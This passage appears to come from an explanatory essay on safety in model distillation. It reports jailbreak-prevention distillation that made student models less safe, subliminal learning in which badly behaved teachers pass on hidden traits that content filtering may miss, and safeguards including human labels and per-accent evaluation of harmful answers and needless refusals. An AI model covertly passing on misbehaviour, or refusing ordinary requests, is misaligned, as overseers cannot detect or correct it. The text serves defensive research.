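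Copying a safe teacher's answers can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models to reproduce OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on a different set of harmful requests, some in other languages. The teacher gave harmful answers to 3.1% of the test requests, and the table gives the percentages for the students.

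| Student | Before training | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma-2-2B's rate rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increases for Gemma and Qwen held up when Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the training, but Llama's small increase was not statistically significant. They had trained only a small set of added weights. Training all of Gemma's weights instead raised its rate almost as much, to 19.8%.

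Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the students' harmful answers come from learning from the teacher's more nuanced answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. The teacher gave too few harmful answers for copying alone to explain the students' errors. A language model classed about a third of the teacher's answers as nuanced and 57% as simple refusals. A student may learn from the nuanced answers to engage with such requests without learning the teacher's limits.

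Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before training, which supports this explanation. But it also used little more than half the data, and a shorter run may have done less damage by itself. Gemma still ended up less safe than before training. All three models also lost between 4 and 9 points on grade-school maths problems, with or without the nuanced answers, so part of the damage was unrelated to those answers.

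The experiment used off-policy training with hard targets from an unrelated teacher, all in text, so its results don't rule out the proposal. Qin and colleagues made models much safer across languages by using a copy of the student as the teacher. But the experiment does suggest caution about copying finished answers from another model. A careful discussion of a sensitive photograph could have the same effect as the nuanced answers in that experiment.

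### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher may also pass on traits that nobody can find in its answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a student on number sequences written by a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Badly behaved teachers passed on their traits in the same way. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that the effect persisted after references to the trait were removed, so filtering by content may not stop it.

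The effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Self-distillation meets that condition, but a frozen copy of the student has no preferences or bad habits that the student lacks, so a hidden signal could pass on little. The risk is greater if developers first train the teacher separately, as *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* does. It could also arise if a speech model learns from its original text backbone, which may still have a fault that later training removed from the speech model.

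Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it depended on LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, and vanished when all the weights were trained. It also depended heavily on the instructions present during training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits partly share a signal, so a student might pick up a neighbouring trait as well. The traits originally studied were simple, such as favourite animals, as Nature Asia notes. These experiments don't involve a teacher and student with different input channels, and when a model teaches itself, wrong transcripts are a more likely source of errors than this effect.

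### Safeguards

Filtering out bad pairs works well if the filter finds the right ones. In the accent example, removing just over a third of the mistranscribed requests would leave fewer than half of the remaining transcripts wrong. Removing 80% instead would raise the student's refusal probability from 0.404 to 0.76.

Transcription errors are hard to find without the correct text. Developers could discard recordings on which the recogniser reports low confidence, but this would probably remove many speakers with unusual accents, leaving the student little practice with those voices. A better recogniser avoids this trade-off. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) lowered Whisper's error rates for all 26 accent groups tested, though the large version's average error rate was still 24.1%.

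True labels are a stronger safeguard, because they don't depend on the transcript. Suppose people listen to some of the accented recordings and mark them as harmful, and the student trains on a refusal for these in place of the teacher's answer. If they label a share q, chosen at random, the student refuses with probability

q + (1 − q) · 0.404.

This probability exceeds one half when q is above about 0.16, so labelling one recording in six would be enough to change the student's most likely answer. Labelling half of them would raise the probability to 0.70. The same approach works for needless refusals if people also label harmless requests and supply helpful answers, but it is less effective for habits of style.

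Another option is to have two recognisers transcribe each recording, and to skip it if one transcript looks harmful and the other harmless. With independent error rates of 5%, only about 0.3% of the remaining transcripts would be wrong. But if both recognisers get 60% of recordings in an accent wrong, they are both wrong 36% of the time and both right only 16% of the time. About 69% of the remaining transcripts are then wrong, and the student's refusal probability falls from 0.404 to 0.32. Skipping disagreements makes the student worse for the speakers who most need protection. In practice, recognisers also tend to struggle with the same speakers, which makes their agreement even less informative.

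Disagreement is more useful for choosing which recordings people should check. Developers could also have the student transcribe each recording and compare the result with the recogniser's transcript. If the student can transcribe an accent that the recogniser can't, the two transcripts will often differ, and a person can decide which is right. This won't catch requests that both transcribe wrongly in the same way, so people should also check some of the matching pairs.

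The training loss can't replace these checks. In *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026), a small model learned from a larger one on hard maths problems, and the KL divergence kept falling even when accuracy on new problems declined. For safety, developers need to measure harmful answers and needless refusals separately for each accent and type of image, using labels that don't come from the teacher. An average over all speakers could look excellent even if the student answers every harmful request in one accent.
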